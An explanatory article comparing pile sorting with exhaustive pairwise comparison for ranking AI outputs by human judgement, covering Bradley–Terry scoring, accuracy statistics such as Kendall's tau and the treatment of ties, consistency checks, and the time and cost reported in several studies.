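# Sorting versus pairwise comparison for ranking AI outputs by human judgement: accuracy, time and effort

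## What does a rater do when sorting outputs or comparing them in pairs?

To rank AI outputs, a person puts several responses to the same request in order of how good they think each one is. The responses may be text, images or video. Developers collect these rankings mainly to train reward models, which learn to predict which output a person would prefer and are then used to train another model. Researchers also rank outputs to compare models, and product developers may do so to choose between wordings of a prompt, the instruction given to the model. The people who judge the outputs are called raters, though many papers call them labellers or annotators.

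In pile sorting, the rater has all the outputs available and places each one in one of several groups ordered from best to worst. In exhaustive pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs at a time and picks the better one, continuing until they have compared every possible pair once.

As an example, a rater receives eight answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" in shuffled order. We call the answers A to H, from the one the rater will eventually rank best to the one they will rank worst.

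### Sorting the eight answers into piles

When sorting, the rater reads each answer and puts it in a pile according to its quality. Early placements are provisional, because a rater who has read only two answers can't yet know how good the best ones are. For example, the rater might put answer C in the top pile, then read A and B, find both clearly better, and move C down. Such revisions are part of the method, so all the answers have to stay available.

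Suppose the rater sorts the eight answers into four piles, with A and B in the best, then C and D, then E and F, and finally G and H in the worst. Eight answers make 28 pairs. The sort orders 24 of them, because each answer ranks above every answer in a lower pile. The other four pairs (A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H) are ties. The number of ties depends on the sizes of the piles, because a pile of m answers contains m(m−1)/2 tied pairs. Two piles of four would leave 12 ties and order only 16 pairs. Piles of one, three, three and one would leave six ties.

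To get a complete order, the rater can then rank the answers within each pile, which here takes four more choices.

Most of the 24 ordered pairs follow from the rater's other decisions by transitivity, the rule that if A beats C and C beats H, then A beats H. A rater who puts A at the top and H at the bottom may never have compared the two directly.

### Judging all 28 pairs

There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of n outputs, because each output is paired with n−1 others and halving the total avoids counting A–B and B–A separately. Four outputs make 6 pairs, eight make 28 and twenty make 190. With eight outputs, our rater makes 28 choices and sees each output seven times, each time next to a different one.

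The simplest way to turn these choices into a ranking is to count wins. If the rater is consistent, A wins seven times, B six, and so on down to H with none. Suppose the rater slips once and prefers E to C, while still preferring C to D and D to E. These three judgements form a contradictory loop called a circular triad. C loses a win and E gains one, so C, D and E tie with four wins each.

The common alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every output a positive score, or strength. The chance that one output beats another is its share of their combined strength:

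P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Only the ratios matter, so the scale is a matter of convention. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, which makes each strength the odds of beating an average item.

A small calculation shows how the strengths come out of the wins. Fifteen raters each judge the three pairs among A, B and C, with these results:

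| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| B | 5 | – | 10 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 5 | – | 8 |

The best-fitting strengths have no general formula, but repeated updating finds them. In Newman's version, the update for A is

new a = [10 × b/(a+b) + 12 × c/(a+c)] ÷ [5/(a+b) + 3/(a+c)]

with A's wins in the upper part and its losses in the lower. Start with every strength at 1. The update gives (5 + 6) ÷ (2.5 + 1.5) = 2.75 for A. Doing the same for B and then C, each time with the newest values, gives 1.68 and 0.77. Rescaling to a geometric mean of 1 turns the three numbers into 1.80, 1.10 and 0.50. A second round gives 2.03, 0.99 and 0.50, and the values settle at 2, 1 and 0.5. As a check, A should beat C with probability 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%, and it did win 12 times out of 15.

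The win totals put the three answers in the same order as the model does. This always happens when every pair has the same number of judgements, and the model then adds only the spacing between items. The two orders can differ only when some pairs have more judgements than others.

The plain model can't fit the 28 choices of a perfectly consistent rater. Newman points out that an item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite strength, and one that loses them all gets zero. A finite solution exists only if chains of wins lead from every item to every other, which can't happen when the rater is perfectly consistent. The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption made before seeing any results that keeps the strengths within bounds. But when one rater judges every pair once, counting wins is simpler and gives the order directly. The model is more useful when many people's choices are pooled.

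### Contradictions and close calls

A rater who sorts answers into piles must put each answer in one pile, even if they feel that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The finished piles can't show this kind of circular preference, so its absence from sorted data doesn't prove that the rater was consistent.

Pairwise data can show that a rater's preferences form a circle. The rater may have slipped or been tired, but may also have used more than one standard, preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) was written in 2022 and is about people whose judgements tune a system's settings. It attributes such reversals to changes of context and cognitive biases over a series of judgements. Drawing on earlier work, it argues that asking raters to rank several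 options at once largely prevents circles, but that a longer list also means more work, which can lead to worse decisions.

Sorting into piles records close calls poorly. The rater may have hesitated for a long time over whether B or C belonged in the top pile, but the result records B over C the same way as A over H. Ties are also ambiguous, since two answers can share a pile because they seem equally good or because the rater had no finer pile to use. A single pairwise choice is not much better, since "A over B" is recorded whether A won easily or barely. With fifteen raters, however, an 8–7 split indicates a much closer call than 15–0.

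A rater sorting a pile can see the whole order throughout, while a rater comparing pairs can't. After judging E against C, for example, the pairwise rater can't see that the choice conflicts with two earlier ones, and has no finished order to check and correct.

### Methods that are easy to confuse with these two

In this field, "sorting" can mean sorting outputs into piles by hand or algorithmic sorting. In algorithmic sorting, the rater sees one pair at a time. A sorting algorithm (the kind of routine that puts a list of names in alphabetical order) chooses each pair based on the rater's earlier judgements and skips pairs whose order it can infer. To the rater, this feels like pairwise comparison with fewer pairs. Any time saved by algorithmic sorting comes from the skipped pairs, while the possible gain from sorting by hand comes from seeing all eight answers together, so results for one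 method are weak evidence about the other.

Rating also differs from both sorting and pairwise comparison. A rater who scores each answer from 1 to 5, or marks it against a rubric, judges it against the scale without directly comparing it to other answers. When a rater sorts answers into four piles, the top pile only means "better than the rest of these", unlike the top score on a four-point scale. It could hold two mediocre answers to a question that every model handled badly. Rating remains distinct from sorting even when outputs are shown together. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of machine translation, annotators saw up to four translations side by side and gave each its own score.

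Raters are known to use scales differently from one another and from one day to the next, which makes scores less reliable. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people rate how positive or negative English words and phrases are on a nine-point scale. When the same person rated the same term twice, the two scores differed in 37% of cases. The exact figure may not apply to AI outputs.

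Kiritchenko and Mohammad prefer best–worst scaling, in which the rater sees a few items at a time, typically four, and names only the best and the worst instead of ranking them all. Choosing A as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D settles five of the six pairs (*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, 2017). A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, so only the order of B and C is unknown. Each item appears in several such sets, and its score is the percentage of times raters chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite a requirement of 1.5 to 2 sets per item, which would mean 12 to 16 screens for our eight answers.

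### Two procedures from practice

The best-known case of people ranking several AI outputs at once comes from OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, a set of language models meant to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labellers first scored each output separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. On the ranking screen that followed, all the outputs for the prompt started in an area headed "To be ranked", and the labeller moved them into columns, which ran from Rank 1 (best) to Rank 5 (worst) in the published screenshot. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality.

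This is about as close to pile sorting as the well-known training projects come, but it is a mixed procedure because labellers read and scored every output before ranking them.

Each labeller ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, a format that Ouyang and colleagues chose in order to speed up the collection of comparisons. They then split every ranking into all its pairs, from 6 pairs for four outputs to 36 for nine, and dropped the ties. Our four piles of two would have supplied 24 training pairs. For each pair, the reward model gives both outputs a score, r, and training reduces the quantity

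−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

averaged over the pairs from that prompt. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with e to the power r as the strength.

Pairs that come from one ranking are not independent evidence. With eight outputs, each one appears in up to seven pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and processing them as one unit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the technique, adds that averaging within each prompt also stops prompts with more outputs from dominating the training. Thousands of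 reported comparisons may therefore come from far fewer separate human choices.

Researchers still split rankings into pairs. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked three AI-written reports at a time, with ties allowed, and the researchers derived three pairwise results from each ranking.

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It asked professional designers and other creative workers to judge AI-generated landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. Four models responded to each prompt, and the rater compared their outputs in all six possible pairs. Each pair appeared side by side, with the prompt and any reference images still in view, and the rater chose the left or the right output. After the last pair, the interface showed the resulting ranking, with the models' names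 hidden, and asked what had influenced the decision. The rater then separately rated each output from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked.

The study collected 5,940 pairwise judgements from 28 evaluators, although the released data file holds 3,174. Hopkins and colleagues pooled the choices with a Bradley–Terry model to score the competing models in each domain and stage of work. The result ranks models across many prompts, whereas our rater wants to rank eight particular answers.

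Other projects spread the pairs over a crowd. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, a paper from the annotation company Rapidata, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) compared four image generators with four images each per prompt. They paired every image with the twelve from rival generators, which makes 96 comparisons per prompt, and collected 26 votes on each comparison. No participant judged more than three pairs in a session, and no one went through them all. A circle in the pooled votes (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) may then reflect differences between people, even if each person is consistent.

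## How is the accuracy of a human ranking measured?

Researchers measure the accuracy of a human ranking by comparing it with a reference ranking, which they treat as correct. Most sets of AI outputs, such as eight explanations of why the sky is blue, don't come with a reference ranking, so researchers have to find or build one. The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on how they did this.

### Where the reference ranking comes from

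One way to measure accuracy is to compare the human ranking with an order set in advance, for example by making worse versions of a good answer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used model-written legal work at three intended levels of quality. However, an answer meant to be poor may turn out better than planned. Deliberate differences may also be larger than those between ordinary outputs, so a rater can do well on such a test and still struggle to rank outputs of similar quality.

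An objective score, such as the number of questions a model answers correctly or tests a program passes, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But it measures only part of quality, since two programs can pass every test even though one is unreadable.

Where no objective score exists, researchers often use expert judgements as the reference. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, used expert scores, preferences and rankings to check how well language models judge long documents. However, experts can disagree, and their consensus can contain a shared bias. If they reached it by comparing pairs, it may also favour raters who compare pairs.

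Using a consensus of models as the reference has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues warn of circularity when a language model supplies the reference labels for testing other models as judges. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) lacked the correct labels for a test of programs that detect toxic comments, so they used the majority vote of the nine programs being compared. Any mistake made by most of the nine was therefore counted as correct.

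Automatic similarity scores measure how closely an output's wording matches a model answer. They cost little to run, but Chen and colleagues note that they capture only limited aspects of quality. Different scores can also produce different rankings. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of the outputs of text-generating systems. On two scores, edit distance and word error rate, the altered systems fell nearly to the bottom of the ranking. On chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters, the ranking hardly changed. Using edit distance as the reference therefore means giving a lot of weight to rare but severe failures.

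The last option is to ask the rater again, for example by showing them the rankings they made with two methods and asking which they prefer. This makes sense when the aim is to capture the rater's own taste. But it measures perceived accuracy, and a rater who overlooked an error the first time may overlook it again.

### Measuring the match

The simplest statistic is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs that the rater puts in the same order as the reference. Kendall's tau uses the same counts:

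tau = (C − D) / [n(n−1)/2]

where C is the number of pairs in the reference order and D the number in the opposite order. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise agreement minus 1, so a rater who gets 90% of pairs right has a tau of 0.8, and one who gets half of them right has a tau of 0.

Remeli and Hardt (2026) point out in *Correct Looks Better* that tau doesn't distinguish one large error from several small ones. Suppose two raters rank eight outputs whose correct order is A to H. One rater puts A fifth instead of first and keeps the others in the correct order. The other swaps A with B, C with D, E with F, and G with H. Each rater reverses four of the 28 pairs, so both have a tau of 20/28, or 0.714.

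Spearman's correlation does separate them, because it uses the distance each item has moved:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n²−1)]

where d is the difference between an item's position in the two rankings. A has moved four places and B to E one place each, so the squares add up to 20 and rho is 0.762. In the ranking with four swaps, eight answers have each moved one place, which gives a sum of 8 and a rho of 0.905.

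Neither statistic gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, which may be all a developer cares about. Top-k recovery is the share of the reference's best k items that also appear in the rater's best k. Top-1 recovery is zero if the rater's only mistake is to swap A and B, but 100% if the only mistake is to swap G and H, although tau is the same in both cases.

### How ties can decide which method wins

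Pile sorting usually produces more ties than pairwise comparison, so which method looks more accurate can depend on how the researcher counts ties.

The reference ranking of our eight answers has no ties. Suppose one rater sorts the answers perfectly into four piles of two. This gives 24 correct pairs, no reversed pairs and four ties. Another rater produces a full ranking but swaps A with B and E with F, which gives 26 correct pairs and two reversed ones.

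| Statistic | Perfect piles of two | Full ranking with two swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement, ties counted as wrong | 0.857 | 0.929 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.926 | 0.857 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| Tau, leaving out tied pairs | 1.000 | 0.857 |
| Tau, ties counted as reversed pairs | 0.714 | 0.857 |

The full ranking does better on two of these statistics, the piles do better on three, and the two tie on plain tau, even though every row is calculated from the same judgements.

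In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain that plain tau equals the average result of breaking every tie at random. This is why the ranking with ties and the full ranking have the same plain tau. Tossing a coin for each of the four tied pairs would get two right and two wrong on average, which gives 26 correct pairs and two reversed ones, as in the full ranking.

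Tau-b corrects for ties by shrinking the denominator:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

where N is the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. For the piles, this is 24/√(28 × 24), or 0.926. According to Corsi and Urbano, plain tau was meant for checking a ranking against a reference, and tau-b for measuring agreement between two rankings when neither is the reference. By that rule, a study of accuracy should use plain tau. In practice researchers often use tau-b for both purposes, and Chen and colleagues report it for agreement with their expert references.

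How a tie should be scored also depends on whether it means "equal" or "undecided", a distinction that *Weighting by Tying* (2023) draws. If the reference ranks A above B, an "equal" tie is a mistake, while an "undecided" tie is only missing information. The number of piles also limits the score. Eight outputs sorted perfectly into two piles of four would get a tau of only 0.571, or a tau-b of 0.756.

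The way a statistic treats ties can make a large difference to the result. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) ranked 18 automatic measures of translation quality by how well they matched expert judgements of English–German translations. One measure, which uses scores from GPT-4 and often gives ties, came first on tau-b, 15th on a version of tau that counts its ties as errors, and sixth on a version of pairwise agreement that gives credit for ties the experts also had. The same arithmetic applies to human raters.

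Deutsch and colleagues found another problem with tau-b, which is undefined when a rater puts every output in one pile because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Researchers usually leave such cases out of the average, which can remove the hardest ones. A measure called MaTESe scored 0.281 on the 773 sentences where it had a tau-b value, while another measure, Metric-X, scored 0.270 on 1,133 sentences. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296.

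A study could avoid most of this by asking raters to order the answers within each pile. Otherwise it could report two numbers that Deutsch and colleagues define for translation measures. The first is the share of the rater's ordered pairs that are right, and the second is the share of all the reference's ordered pairs that the rater got right. The perfect piles would score 100% on the first and 86% on the second, and the full ranking would score 93% on both. A reader could then see that the piles contain no errors but leave some pairs undecided.

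### Why agreement between raters isn't accuracy

Without a reference, researchers often report reliability instead, meaning how far rankings agree between raters or between two sessions of one rater. Several statistics are in common use:

- The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs, and not from the raters or from chance.
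- Kappa measures how often two raters choose the same category, after allowing for chance. If two raters each make four piles of two and agree on six of the eight placements, they agree 75% of the time. Chance alone would give 25%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.67. Weighted kappa also takes account of how many piles apart two placements are.
- Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with ranks as well as categories.
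- Test–retest reliability compares two sessions of the same rater, using tau-b or any of the statistics above.

None of these uses a reference, so raters who share a bias can score perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose F is the longest of our eight answers, and ten raters all put it first because of its length, with the other seven in the correct order. The raters agree completely, but each of their rankings reverses five pairs and has a tau of 0.643 against the reference. Adding more raters with the same bias wouldn't make the result more accurate.

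*Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey* (Del Grande and Kaczorowski, 2023) randomly assigned 36 patients and clinicians either to rate or to rank possible priorities for heart care, and 30 finished. Both groups had the same six items at the top, in slightly different orders. Krippendorff's alpha between the two group rankings was 0.811, but it covered only the 11 items that were on both groups' final lists. Each list had 16 items, so the groups disagreed more than the alpha suggests. Nobody knows the correct order of priorities, so the study can measure reliability but can't show which group's ranking was more accurate. Neither group sorted items into piles or judged all the pairs.

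Low reliability limits how accurate a rater can be. If a rater ranks the eight answers twice without ties and reverses six pairs the second time, one of the two rankings must be wrong on each of those pairs. The rater therefore made at least three errors per ranking on average, so their average tau against the correct ranking can't be higher than 0.786. High reliability, however, doesn't guarantee that a ranking is right.

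### Counting contradictions in pairwise judgements

Exhaustive pairwise comparison allows one more check, which is to count the circular triads. If the rater never declares a tie, the number follows from the win totals:

circular triads = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − sum of s(s−1)/2

where s is the number of wins for each output. Eight answers make 56 groups of three. For a perfectly consistent rater, with win totals from 7 down to 0, the sum is also 56, so there are no circular triads. Our rater who slipped and preferred E to C has win totals of 7, 6, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The sum is then 55, which leaves one circular triad.

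The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest possible number. For an even number of items, the largest possible number is (n³ − 4n)/24, or 20 for eight items, so one circular triad gives a coefficient of 0.95. If a rater chose at random, a quarter of all groups of three would be circular on average, which is 14 triads and a coefficient of about 0.3. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where to place labels on maps, computed the coefficient for each participant to check whether that person could judge the options reliably.

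*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) points out that this check needs no extra comparisons and no reference ranking. But it misses the most likely kind of error, which is swapping two answers next to each other in quality. If the rater prefers B to A and gets every other pair right, the choices form a different consistent order, with no circular triads. Preferring E to C instead creates one, and preferring H to A creates six. The further apart two answers are in quality, the more circular triads a mistake produces, so the coefficient detects careless slips much better than wrong decisions on close calls.

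*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) also found in simulations that a test based on circular triads often failed to detect comparisons that didn't fit a single order. The simulations used a version of the test for comparisons that record the strength of each preference. Allowing ties can also raise the maximum number of contradictions. With four items and no ties, at most two of the four groups of three can be contradictory, but *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that all four can be if ties are allowed. The maximum of 20 for eight items therefore applies only if the rater always picks a winner.

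A consistent rater isn't necessarily accurate. Someone who always picks the longer answer would have a consistency coefficient of 1, as long as no two answers had the same length. Raters can also agree with one another while each is inconsistent. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), a study of augmented reality, explains that this happens when participants make the same contradictory choices.

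We can't use the coefficient to decide whether pile sorting or pairwise comparison is better, because piles can't contain circular triads. They would get a perfect score even if the rater had placed the answers at random.

### Two checks against an outside measure

Some studies have checked people's or models' judgements against an outside measure. The two described here show how this is done, though neither compares pile sorting with exhaustive pairwise comparison.

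The first is a small study at the University of Regensburg, *Applying Voting Methods in User Research* (Sageder, Demleitner and colleagues, 2019). In it, 24 people clicked on targets with a computer mouse set to four different speeds, and each person's average time at each speed served as the reference. Participants then judged how quickly they had hit the targets in two ways. They rated each speed on a five-point scale of agreement (a Likert-type item), and they ranked the speeds by putting four paper strips in order, without ties. Half began with the ratings and half with the strips, and they could try the speeds again while deciding.

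Sageder and colleagues combined the individual answers into group rankings using means, medians and two voting methods. The Borda count gives each option points based on its position in each person's ranking. The Schulze method is a Condorcet method, so an option that beats every other option head to head always wins. The head-to-head results come from the rankings, so no participant had to judge pairs.

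All the methods agreed on the best and worst speeds. With either voting method, the ratings and the paper strips gave the same full order, which matched the order from the measured times. But when the researchers combined the times using the mean or median instead of a voting method, the two middle speeds ranked differently. The measured times therefore gave the study more than one possible reference ranking.

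Sageder and colleagues call their results "preliminary weak evidence", which seems right. Once the best and worst speeds were settled, only the order of the middle two was left, and a random guess would get that right half the time. The study compared group rankings, so it doesn't show how accurately any one person ordered the speeds.

*Correct Looks Better* is much larger, but its judges were language models, not people. Remeli and Hardt ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five sets of questions with known answers. The reference was the share of questions each model answered correctly. Without access to the answer key, a judge model compared two answers to the same question and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt then combined the choices with a Bradley–Terry model. For comparison, they had the judge mark each answer on its own as correct, incorrect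 or not attempted, which is a simple form of rating.

With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, Kendall's tau against the reference was as follows:

| Question set | Pairwise comparison | Marking each answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
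| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.24 |

Remeli and Hardt's abstract reports a Spearman correlation above 0.9, but the match was clearly weaker on SimpleQA, where the pairwise ranking put about a fifth of the model pairs in the wrong order. The judge answered only 4.9% of those questions correctly. Remeli and Hardt argue that pairwise comparison helps most when the judge is weak, and on SimpleQA it did better than marking answers separately for three of the four weak judges they tested. Still, two of those judges, phi-4 and gemma-3-27b-it, reached a tau of only 0.16 and 0.24 with pairwise comparison. On the other four question sets, gpt-oss-20b did slightly better by marking answers separately.

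Remeli and Hardt also dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which makes the correct order easier to recover. This seems to have mattered little, since tau for GSM8K fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 when they put the dropped models back.

A more serious problem is that a judge can produce the right ranking for the wrong reason. In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. Yet these comparisons alone gave an average tau of 0.68. This is partly because some models kept repeating themselves after giving their answer. The judge was less likely to choose these answers, and the models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate. When Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one answer in pairs where both were correct or both were incorrect, its chance of winning fell from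 65% to 29%. A judge that relied on repetition would rank the models well only until someone fixed the problem.

These figures also describe rankings of whole models over at least 126 questions each, so many individual mistakes cancel out. That doesn't happen when a person ranks eight answers to a single question, so their ranking could have a much lower tau than those in the table.

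## How much time does each method take?

The time a ranking takes depends on how many judgements the rater makes, how long each decision takes, how much they read and how often they change their mind:

total time = (number of judgements × time per judgement) + reading time + revision time

Exhaustive pairwise comparison of n outputs takes n(n−1)/2 judgements, so doubling the number of outputs roughly quadruples the work. Pile sorting takes n placements, one for each output, plus any moves the rater makes afterwards. The table shows both counts and the corresponding word counts for 300-word outputs.

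| Outputs | Pairs to judge | First placements in piles | Words on screen, all pairs | Words in one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 | 16,800 | 2,400 |
| 16 | 120 | 16 | 72,000 | 4,800 |
| 30 | 435 | 30 | 261,000 | 9,000 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 | 735,000 | 15,000 |

If several people each judge every pair, the total number of judgements grows in proportion to the number of people. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) gives the total as m × n(n−1)/2 for m raters and n answers, so five raters and eight answers need 140 judgements.

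These counts make pile sorting look faster than it is, because placing an answer in a pile is a bigger decision than choosing between two answers. A rater placing the sixth answer has to weigh it against the five already sorted, or at least against a rough idea of what each pile contains. Ordering the answers within each pile takes further decisions. In its simulations, *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* counts ranking a small group of texts as one call to a language model, the same as judging one pair. That may be reasonable for a model, but a person takes longer to rank five texts than to choose between two.

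### Reading and rereading

Exhaustive pairwise comparison of n outputs shows the rater each one n−1 times. With eight answers of 300 words, the rater sees 28 pairs of 600 words each, or 16,800 words, while reading every answer once takes 2,400. At 240 words a minute, the comparisons would take 70 minutes to read, and a single reading of each answer would take 10.

In practice, nobody rereads an answer in full seven times. By the third or fourth time, the rater remembers roughly what it said and skims it, or looks only for the detail that will decide the choice. Suppose they read each answer fully the first time and reread a share s of it on each of the n−2 later occasions. With w words per answer, the total is

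words read = n × w × [1 + s(n−2)]

A rater who rereads the whole answer each time (s = 1) reads 16,800 words, and one who rereads none of it (s = 0) reads 2,400. Rereading a fifth of the answer each time (s = 0.2) brings the total to 5,280 words, which takes 22 minutes.

Sorting involves rereading too. A rater who can't decide whether F belongs in the third pile may open E again, and moving C down may mean another look at A and B. If the rater goes back to each answer v times on average, the total is n × w × (1 + s × v). If they go back to each answer twice and reread a fifth of it each time, the total is 3,360 words, or 14 minutes. Pairwise comparison would then involve about 1.6 times as much reading as pile sorting, instead of 7 times as much. Sorting's advantage would disappear if the rater went back to each answer six times.

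The share of text that raters reread may also differ between the methods. A pairwise rater can see both answers, while someone sorting eight long answers on a laptop probably can't see them all at once, so has to scroll or rely on memory.

Moving the answers around also takes time. *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) studied this by asking crowdworkers to drag random numbers between 0 and 100 into increasing order. Numbers take almost no reading and have an obvious order, so the task mostly measures handling time. The researchers also excluded the workers whose sorting times varied most. Sorting AI outputs probably involves much more hesitation.

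### How long a pair of AI outputs takes

Reading can account for most of the time spent on a pair. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) found that people took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult request. When they also marked the passages they liked or disliked, they took 455 seconds, only 9% more, probably because they had to read both responses carefully in either case. At 419 seconds a pair, our 28 pairs would take more than three hours, although a rater who kept seeing the same eight answers would speed up.

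Other studies report much shorter times. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces of legal work and 4.73 minutes to score one piece with a rubric.

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) is closer to our example. It used answers of about 270 words, half written by people and half by language models, and reports about 0.6 minutes per pairwise judgement. A "judgement" seems to be one rater's answer about one quality criterion. The study collected 47,320 judgements on 1,352 pairs, or exactly 35 per pair, which fits five raters each answering for seven criteria. Reading a whole pair in 0.6 minutes would also mean reading about 900 words a minute. If this interpretation is right, a rater who answered for all seven criteria would spend about 4.2 minutes on a pair. Our 28 pairs would then take nearly two hours, compared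 with 17 minutes if 0.6 minutes covered a whole pair.

Reading time also limits how much faster a comparison can be than a rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged short image captions, and comparing them wasn't significantly faster than rating them. A rating took about 10 seconds on average, and reading the caption took up a substantial part of that.

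### Four ways of judging the same eight texts

*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans* (Popp, Keck and colleagues, 2025) compares the time taken by exhaustive pairwise comparison and three other methods on the same AI outputs. The study did not include pile sorting, so it can't show whether pile sorting is faster than pairwise comparison. It does show in detail what judging every pair of eight texts involves.

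Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IIS picked four models from different parts of a public leaderboard in March 2024: GPT-4, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Luminous Base. Each model answered the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" 20 times, using a short passage from the institute's intranet. The researchers kept the best and worst answer from each model, which gave them eight texts, most under 100 words.

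Raters judged the texts on honesty, comprehensibility and four narrower criteria under each, such as correctness and fluency, for ten criteria in all. Popp and colleagues randomly assigned 20 people to four methods, five to each. They also collected written comments and interviewed everyone afterwards, counting these as the fifth and sixth methods.

| Method | What each rater did | Mean minutes | Pay per rater |
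|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 pairs, ten criteria each | 61.42 | €12.28 |
| Best–worst scaling | 28 screens of four texts, one criterion each | 38.24 | €7.65 |
| Yes/no criteria | 8 texts, ten criteria each | 32.62 | €6.52 |
| Direct rating from 1 to 5 | 8 texts, ten criteria each | 26.44 | €5.29 |

Judging all the pairs took 2.3 times as long as direct rating. The pairwise and best–worst scaling times can't be compared directly, because the pairwise raters judged more criteria. They answered 280 questions, judging every pair on all ten criteria. The best–worst raters judged only overall honesty and overall comprehensibility, and made 56 choices by picking a best and a worst on each screen. Dividing the session times by these numbers gives about 13 seconds per pairwise answer and 41 seconds per best or worst choice.

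Best–worst scaling took less time than pairwise comparison, even though it showed raters twice as many texts (112 versus 56). Because the texts were short and repeated, the number of questions seems to have affected the time more than the amount of reading did. A pairwise rater who answered only one question per pair would finish in well under an hour, but would still need more than a tenth of the original time because they would have to read each pair.

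Popp and colleagues then estimated what a full study would cost, by multiplying the pay per rater by the number of raters needed for enough statistical power:

| Method | Raters needed to compare 8 texts | Cost | Raters needed to compare 4 models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 187 | €2,297 | 299 | €3,673 |
| Best–worst scaling | 153 | €1,170 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes/no criteria | 160 | €1,044 | 382 | €2,492 |
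| Direct rating | 13 | €69 | 32 | €169 |

For eight texts, comparing all pairs costs 33 times as much as direct rating, mostly because it needs 14 times as many raters. Longer sessions account for only a factor of 2.3. The numbers of raters were calculated from effect sizes, which probably come from the study itself. If so, they are based on five people per method and could easily change with a larger sample. The mean times are more reliable than the euro totals, though they also come from only five people per method.

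#### Did the methods give the same ranking?

For the eight texts, Popp and colleagues found a Kendall's tau above 0.5 between most methods. The exception was best–worst scaling, which agreed less well with the others on comprehensibility. In the published total scores, all pairs and direct rating ranked the texts in the same order except for the two lowest, which were swapped, giving a tau of 0.93.

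The methods agreed this closely partly because three of the eight texts were nonsense. One was a colon followed by the letters A to E, and another repeated the same phrase until it ran out of space. All four methods ranked the five sensible texts above these three, so they agreed on at least 15 of the 28 pairs. Even if two methods ordered the texts within each group at random, their tau would average 15/28, or about 0.54. Outputs from current models are rarely this easy to tell apart.

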